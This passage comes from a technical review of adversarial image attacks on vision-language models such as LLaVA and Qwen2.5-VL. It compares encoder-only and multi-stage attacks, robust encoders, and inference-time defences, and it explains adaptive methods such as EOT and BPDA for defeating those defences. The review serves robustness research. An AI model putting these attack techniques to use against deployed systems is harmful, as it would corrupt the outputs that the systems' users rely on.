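| Multi-stage attack | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| Encoder only, 100 steps | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

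If the single attack also ran for 100 iterations, each step through the whole model took about three times as long. With 100 steps and a budget of 4/255, the saving over the multi-stage attack is about fivefold. The eightfold saving that Mei and colleagues advertise comes from a version with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255.

Zini and colleagues measured memory use on newer models. Attacking Qwen2.5-VL or Granite-Vision through the whole model used 44% to 47% of an 80-gigabyte H100 GPU's memory, while attacking only the encoder used 13% to 16%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image. The attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

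### Success rates on four newer models

Zini and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures with 50 steps of a sign-gradient attack and asked each model for a one-sentence description. For targeted attacks, they paired each picture with another at random and tried to make its vectors match the other's. They used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to judge whether two descriptions meant the same thing.

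| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted success at 0.05 / 0.20, % | Untargeted success at 0.05 / 0.20, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2 / 25.0 | 93.7 / 97.5 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2 / 45.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4 / 29.5 | 99.8 / 99.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0 / 1.6 | 93.0 / 97.1 |

The budgets are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.05 allows a change of almost 13 brightness steps and 0.20 allows 51. Even the smaller budget is more than three times the usual 4/255. The untargeted rates have no baseline, because Zini and colleagues don't report how often the judge finds a difference when the picture has only random noise.

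They describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. But the success rate of those attacks didn't rise when the budget quadrupled, and untargeted attacks succeeded against the model at least 93% of the time. A poor search would explain both results, perhaps because mean squared error is a bad objective for matching the chosen vectors with this encoder. None of the four models had a robust encoder.

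### How much of the weakness is in the encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues tested this indirectly with the 2024 transfer test mentioned earlier, which gave LLaVA images made through the whole of OpenFlamingo. They also ran it in the other direction and with robust encoders, always at 4/255. The columns show the encoder in the model that received the images:

| Images made against | Tested on | CLIP | TeCoA-2 | FARE-2 | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
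|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | LLaVA | 25.5 | 102.5 | 115.9 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 75.7 |

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo share CLIP's encoder and little else, so the damage that carried over between them must have worked mainly through the encoder. Most of the damage carried over, given clean scores of 115.5 for LLaVA and 79.7 for OpenFlamingo. Some of it depended on the rest of the model, since images made directly against LLaVA lowered its score to 3.1, while transferred images lowered it to 25.5.

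With robust encoders, the scores stayed within about six points of the clean ones. Several were higher, probably because the clean scores come from a larger set of images. This shows that replacing the encoder protects against images made for the old one, which is a much easier test than an attack on the robust encoder itself.

The encoder shifts reported earlier fit this account. They were measured with an attack on the class token that used only the encoder. After the attack, the squared distance from the original clean value was about 11 times as large for CLIP's output as for FARE-4's.

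Mei and colleagues also found that attacking an encoder mainly harms models that use that encoder. They attacked the encoder of Qwen-VL, an older relative of Qwen2.5-VL, at 16/255. Qwen-VL's COCO score dropped from about 138 on clean images to 19.3 on the attacked images, while LLaVA still scored 119.4 on the same attacked images.

### One image for every prompt

An attack through the language model works best on the task it was made for. When Mei and colleagues used a single APGD attack against LLaVA's captions, the COCO score fell to 13.1, but VQAv2 accuracy on images attacked this way was still 45.9%. Attacks made for VQAv2 lowered VQAv2 accuracy to 25.3% but left the COCO score at 58.5. The encoder-only attack uses the same altered version of each photograph for both tasks, and it lowered the COCO score to 7.1 and VQAv2 accuracy to 38.4%.

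The encoder-only attack is a realistic model of someone who posts an altered picture without knowing what users will ask about it. It is a poor measure of worst-case accuracy on questions, since the multi-stage attack reduced the same model's VQAv2 accuracy to 0.0%.

One likely reason is that a model can often guess an answer from the question alone. "Is the man wearing a hat?" has only two likely answers, so the model still has a fair chance of being right when the attack erases the man from the encoder's output. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA gives more attention to the prompt in question answering than in captioning (0.47 against 0.35) and slightly less to the image (0.08 against 0.10). An attack that uses the text loss can push the model towards a wrong answer, but an encoder-only attack has no information about which answers are wrong.

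### Changes the language model ignores

The encoder-only attack treats any large change as progress, whether or not the language model uses that part of the output. In *PA-Attack* (2026), Mei, Wang and colleagues masked half of the encoder's vectors and found that LLaVA kept much of its performance, so many of the vectors are redundant. They also found that a few vectors dominate the plain distance attack. Their remedy weights each vector by the attention it gets from the class token and adds a direction to move in:

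$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\big[-\cos(v_j, v'_j) + \lambda \cos(v'_j, p_j)\big]$$

Here *v*<sub>j</sub> and *v*′<sub>j</sub> are the clean and attacked vectors of square *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is its weight. The vector *p*<sub>j</sub> comes from a prototype, which is the average output for a group of other images. The prototype is chosen to be as unlike the clean image as possible. Attention shifts during the attack, so the attack recalculates the weights partway through. Across several tasks and models, it lowered scores by 75.1% on average.

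Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, examined where in the image the changes fall. They ranked the image squares by importance to CLIP's encoder and, separately, to LLaVA, took the top 20% of each ranking, and divided the number of squares in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.112, and two random choices of 20% would give about 0.04/0.36 = 0.111. Knowing which squares mattered most to the encoder therefore did not help predict which mattered most to LLaVA.

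They then compared VT-Attack, an existing encoder-only attack, with a map of the squares most relevant to the image's description. The overlap was 0.130, again barely above chance. The map is only a rough guide to what LLaVA uses (their overlap was 0.223), but the squares it picked out do matter, since masking them removed far more of the caption's key words than masking the same number at random.

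TeCoA gives another reason to distrust distance as a measure of damage. TeCoA-4's clean output is far from the original CLIP's, at an average squared distance of 292.7, yet LLaVA still scores 88.3 with it on clean COCO images. An attack designed to maximise distance reached only 81.9 on FARE-4, while the multi-stage attack cut LLaVA's score with that encoder to 40.9. The comparison is loose because the distances are for class tokens on ImageNet pictures, but the direction of a shift can evidently matter more than its size.

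### Do encoder-only attacks flatter FARE?

FARE trains the encoder to keep its output stable under attack, and an encoder-only attack tries to change that same output. Testing FARE with such an attack could therefore make it look more robust than it is. The training and the attack don't match exactly, because FARE's loss covers only the class token, while Mei and colleagues attack the patch tokens.

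No published test appears to have run both kinds of attack on the same robust encoder with the same budget and images. The closest evidence comes from combining two papers. Mei and colleagues attacked TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 at 8/255, in models whose clean COCO scores match those Schlarmann and colleagues reported. The table compares these 8/255 results with the multi-stage scores at 4/255. The last column gives the score on images that Mei and colleagues made to attack the other robust encoder.

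| Model and encoder | Multi-stage, 4/255 | Encoder only, 8/255 | Encoder only, 8/255, made against the other encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, TeCoA-4 | 35.3 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| LLaVA, FARE-4 | 40.9 | 48.6 | 25.1 |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA-4 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE-4 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 22.6 |

With FARE, the encoder-only attack did less damage than the multi-stage attack in both models, despite having twice the budget. The encoder-only search must therefore have missed images that do more damage, unless the two random samples differed greatly. With TeCoA, the encoder-only attack lowered scores more than the multi-stage attack, though barely on OpenFlamingo. The two encoders score within six points of each other under the multi-stage attack, but FARE leads by 16 to 23 points under the encoder-only attack.

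The last column is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on combining results from different papers. Images made against TeCoA lowered LLaVA's score with FARE to 25.1, about half its score on images made against FARE itself. An attack made against an encoder should normally work better on that encoder than one made against a different encoder. FARE's training may have left the distance with gradients that don't help the search find effective attacks.

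The paper's text gives TeCoA an average advantage of 39.3 points over the original CLIP, but the scores in its table give an advantage of 19.4 points. Someone should repeat the test before relying on the exact gaps.

Malik, Naseer and Khan tested LLaVA with their retrained FARE at 8/255 and measured 48.55 under a single attack and 17.91 under the multi-stage attack. The 48.6 from the encoder-only attack is close to the single-attack result, though the models differ. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) also attacks CLIP, TeCoA and FARE through the encoder, pulling each image towards a target text and away from its true class. It tests them as classifiers, without a language model, so it can't settle the question for captions.

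An encoder-only run could still be useful as an extra stage of the multi-stage attack. At Mei and colleagues' speeds, it would add about a fifth to the attack's running time. Based on the table, images made against TeCoA may also be worth trying on a FARE encoder.

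## Defences added at inference time and how they are tested, 2024 to 2026

Some defences leave the model's weights alone and change its input, by adding words to the prompt, adding noise to the image or moving its pixels slightly. This takes far less computation than training a robust encoder, but it makes a misleading test easy to run. If researchers attack the undefended model and turn on the defence only when scoring the results, even the multi-stage attack may miss images that would make the defended system fail.

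### Attacks that include the defence

If a defence changes the image with a function *T* and replaces the prompt *z* with *z*′, users see the output of *M*(*T*(*x* + δ), *z*′). A robust score is an upper bound for that system only if it is measured on images passed through the defence. An attack that uses the original prompt and the unprocessed image is optimised against the undefended model, so extra iterations or references make its images more damaging to that model, but not necessarily to the defended one.

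An adaptive attack puts the defence inside the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(T(x + \delta),\, y \mid z'\big)$$

If a defence changes the prompt in a fixed way, the attacker only has to use the new prompt during the attack. Changes to the image can be harder to handle, because the transformation *T* may be random or have no useful derivative.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with randomness. The attacker maximises the average loss over the random versions *t* of the defence, and estimates that average from *K* samples:

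$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(t(x+\delta), y)\big] \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(t_k(x+\delta), y)$$

Suppose the slope for one pixel's red value is +3, −1, +2 and −2 under four random versions. An attack that sampled only the second version would lower the value, but expectation over transformation (EOT) raises it because the average slope is +0.5. Averaging *K* samples makes each iteration take about *K* times as much computation. With too few samples, the direction of each step is partly random, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

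When a defence includes a step without a useful derivative, attackers use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Rounding pixel values, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would otherwise stop the attack. BPDA applies the real defence in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a simpler function in the backward pass, often the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged.

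Random defences also complicate the multi-stage attack's scoring because, as with random classifiers, one unlucky draw could end the attack on an image and make the defence look weaker than it is. The researcher can avoid this by fixing one draw per image for scoring or averaging over several draws.

### Changing the wording of the prompt

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design*, tried adding text before the request for a caption. One version told the model that the image was adversarially perturbed, and another that it could be. A third was an unrelated sentence about clouds over a forgotten city, and a fourth was a string of random characters.

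They attacked two sizes of LLaVA with a single APGD run of 100 iterations at 8/255, on 1,000 images per dataset. They first made the images with the original prompt, then repeated the attack with the new prompt. The table gives COCO CIDEr scores:

| Text added | 7B, clean | 7B, attack uses old prompt | 7B, attack uses new prompt | 13B, attack uses old prompt | 13B, attack uses new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
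| None | 119.02 | 12.54 | 12.54 | 6.98 | 6.98 |
| Image is perturbed | 64.11 | 54.05 | 14.60 | 114.65 | 30.13 |
| Image could be perturbed | 112.78 | 91.46 | 26.56 | 113.54 | 31.21 |
| Random characters | 120.90 | 94.61 | 28.18 | 111.69 | 30.28 |

When the attack used the old prompt, most of the additions brought the scores close to the clean level. The random characters worked about as well as the warnings, so the meaning of the added text can't explain the effect. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their inputs when those inputs are hard to relate to each other. A simpler explanation is that the attack had fitted the image to one exact sequence of words, and any new text disturbed that fit. In the adaptive tests, most of the gain disappeared once the attack used the new prompt, which supports this explanation.

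One defence tested on VQAv2 used a language model to rewrite each question with the possible attack in mind. For the 7B model, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 26.73% to 49.95% when the attack used the original question, but accuracy was only 26.08% when the attack used the rewritten one. For the 13B model, accuracy rose from 33.56% to 63.2% in the first case and fell to 30.37% in the second, so the defence did not help against an attacker who knew about it. The paper's table of adaptive results makes 30.37% look like an improvement because it repeats the 7B model's baseline of 26.73% in the 13B rows.

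The captioning scores of about 30 under the adaptive attack could still reflect a small real benefit, or the search may have been poor, since the attack used one run against one caption.

In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan re-tested the same four additions on captioning with the multi-stage attack at 8/255. The gains were now only marginal for LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, but more useful for models with robust encoders. They recommend prompt changes only as a supplement to a robust encoder.

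They don't say directly whether the attack used the altered prompts, but they warn in their appendix that an attacker who knew the wording could make more sophisticated images, which suggests that it didn't. If so, the multi-stage attack's images still worked after an unexpected change of wording, whereas the single attack's images in 2024 mostly didn't. The two studies also used different models, so the stronger attack may not be the only reason for the different results.

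### Adding random noise

Malik, Naseer and Khan had more success adding uniform or Gaussian noise to the image just before LLaVA processed it. They again used the original CLIP encoder, which otherwise scores close to zero under the multi-stage attack.

The paper calls this a black-box setting, though the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients and lacks only information about the defence. It describes that missing information in two ways. In the introduction, the attacker doesn't know which operations the user applies to the image, but in the description of the experiment, the attacker doesn't know the particular noise drawn. The second attacker is much stronger, because knowing the type and range of the noise is enough to use expectation over transformation (EOT).

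One test of adding noise at inference built expectation over transformation (EOT) into the multi-stage attack, averaging the loss over several noisy copies of the image. The range of noise in the attack covered the noise used at inference. The defence still raised captioning and question answering scores from near zero to levels comparable with robust models, and clean performance stayed largely intact.

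To explain this, they compared the encoder's outputs for attacked and clean images, measured after LLaVA's connecting network. With the original CLIP, the cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise to the attacked images. With their adversarially trained model, it was already about 0.95 and hardly changed. They conclude that CLIP's outputs for attacked images are unstable and that noise moves them back towards the outputs for clean images. But an EOT attack looks for changes that still work after noise is added, so the explanation holds only if the attack fails to find them.

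Despite the EOT result, they write that the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they present noise only as a practical defence against attackers with limited knowledge. They don't say what a fully white-box adversary would do differently. It might know the exact noise and attack the noisy image directly. Drawing fresh noise for each request could prevent that, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using more EOT samples or iterations. The description of the EOT attack doesn't give the number of noisy copies, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

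### Smoothing and shifting the image

Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, proposed a defence based on how the encoder divides an image into square patches. They shifted every pixel of an attacked image sideways, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the other. A shift of three pixels weakened the attack substantially. Shifts of 14 pixels, the width of one patch in LLaVA's encoder, and 28 pixels helped much less.

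A 14-pixel shift moves each square's contents intact into the neighbouring square, whereas a three-pixel shift changes where the pixels lie within the squares. The attack therefore seems to depend on the exact arrangement of pixels inside each square. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, showed the same pattern at their own square widths.

SmoothShift smooths the image slightly by averaging each pixel with similar neighbours, then moves, rotates or rescales it. It picks the methods and their settings at random for each image. Chen and colleagues kept each image's settings fixed across all attack rounds to avoid counting an unlucky choice of settings as a successful attack.

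Their main test used up to five APGD runs of 100 iterations, each against a different reference, and kept the lowest score for each of 500 images. The attack ignored the defence. At 4/255 it gave these scores:

| Model and dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, SmoothShift | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO (CIDEr) | 115.13 | 114.25 | 14.95 | 101.94 |
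| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA (%) | 48.61 | 45.78 | 10.92 | 42.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 (%) | 76.40 | 75.71 | 30.34 | 69.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 (%) | 80.44 | 79.07 | 14.58 | 73.56 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, VQAv2 (%) | 75.82 | 74.82 | 34.14 | 71.72 |

The attack was weak even against the undefended model. LLaVA still scored 30.34% on VQAv2 under it, compared with 0.0% under the full 2024 procedure. Chen and colleagues mention neither a final single-precision run nor targeted runs towards wrong answers.

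They also compare SmoothShift with a version of Robust-LLaVA, which scored 76.54 on COCO at 4/255. Its developers measured almost the same score, 76.59, when they attacked it directly, so the attacker in this comparison evidently had the gradients of the robust model but not those of SmoothShift. When Malik, Naseer and Khan tested a LLaVA with the same robust encoder on attack images made against the original CLIP, it scored 110.32, higher than SmoothShift's 101.94. The two tests used different samples and attacks, but they give no reason to think SmoothShift is the stronger defence.

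For the adaptive test, Chen and colleagues combined expectation over transformation (EOT) with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack used exact gradients where available and approximated them for one smoothing method, which uses a threshold to include or exclude each neighbour. The attack drew new settings for the defence each time it evaluated the loss, and the researchers drew separate settings for scoring.

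This attack partly got around SmoothShift. Accuracy fell, generally further with more EOT samples, but stayed above the undefended model's at both 2/255 and 4/255. That standard is easy to meet, because the undefended accuracies, measured under the weak attack, were 14.88% and 10.92% respectively. The largest attack used 20 samples, which with 100 iterations and five references means up to 10,000 passes through the model per image instead of 500. A larger attack might lower accuracy further.

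The adaptive test covered only TextVQA. The COCO score of 101.94 and the newer models' VQAv2 results therefore measure only how well SmoothShift disrupts images made to attack the model without the defence.

### Lowering the image's energy

Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, presented a method called ET3 at the computer vision conference CVPR. It changes the image by gradient descent, as an attack does, but to strengthen the encoder's response to recognisable objects. CLIP compares the image with about 21,000 label names from ImageNet, which gives a score *f*<sub>k</sub> for each label. The energy is

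$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} \exp f_k(x)$$

and each step moves the image towards lower energy:

$$x^{(t)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t-1)} - \alpha \nabla_x E(x^{(t-1)})\big)$$

Here Π limits the Euclidean length of the total change. The steps use only the encoder, and LLaVA then receives the altered image. One step adds 2.3% to LLaVA's running time and two steps add 7.7%.

The direction of the step is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the labels' scores:

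$$-\nabla_x E(x) = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x f_k(x)$$

Mirza and colleagues prove that one step can restore the correct label in a classifier with two classes, even though the weights *p*<sub>k</sub> are the current probabilities and so give more weight to the wrong label that an attack has put first. They assume that the scores change linearly near the image, that the correct label's weighted gradient is sufficiently longer than the wrong one's, and that the allowed change is large enough to overcome the wrong label's lead.

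Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.4 and a gradient of length 6, the wrong label has a probability of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1, and the two gradients are perpendicular. With α = 0.1, the correct label's score rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 6² = 1.44 and the wrong label's by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1² = 0.06. The correct label started 0.41 behind and finishes 0.97 ahead. If the two lengths were swapped, the same step would widen the wrong label's lead. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an adaptive attacker, who can look for images where its assumption fails, and it doesn't cover captions.

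The supplement to *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* (2026) reports tests of its defence, ET3, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the 2024 attack procedure with perturbations of up to 4/255. When the attack was not designed to counter the defence, one step of ET3 raised the COCO score from 2.7 to 68.2 with the original CLIP and from 42.2 to 57.7 with FARE-4.

Mirza and colleagues then ran an adaptive version with BPDA on 200 samples in total, apparently 50 from each of four datasets. ET3 isn't random, so the attack didn't need EOT. The figures average two CIDEr scores and two question answering accuracies:

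| Encoder | No defence | ET3, attack ignores it | ET3, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| TeCoA-2 | 18.3 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| FARE-2 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| FARE-4 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

The adaptive attack removed over three quarters of ET3's gain with the original CLIP, and the score on COCO fell from 19.2 to 3.5. Most of the gain remained with robust encoders. Mirza and colleagues conclude that ET3 amplifies robustness the encoder already has.

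The supplement doesn't explain why the COCO score under the attack that ignored ET3 was 19.2, far below the 68.2 from the larger test. Chen and colleagues ran ET3 themselves and measured 23.90, although their attack was weaker and had left the undefended model at 14.95. It is therefore also uncertain how much ET3 helps against attackers who don't know about it.

The remaining gains with robust encoders may also be overstated. On Flickr30k with FARE-4, the score was 39.9 under the adaptive attack and 39.5 under the one that ignored ET3. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the images made without that knowledge, so a complete search would leave a score of at most 39.5. In their tests on classifiers, Mirza and colleagues therefore counted an image as broken if either attack succeeded. Keeping the lower of the two scores for each caption and answer would apply the same rule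 to LLaVA without running new attacks.
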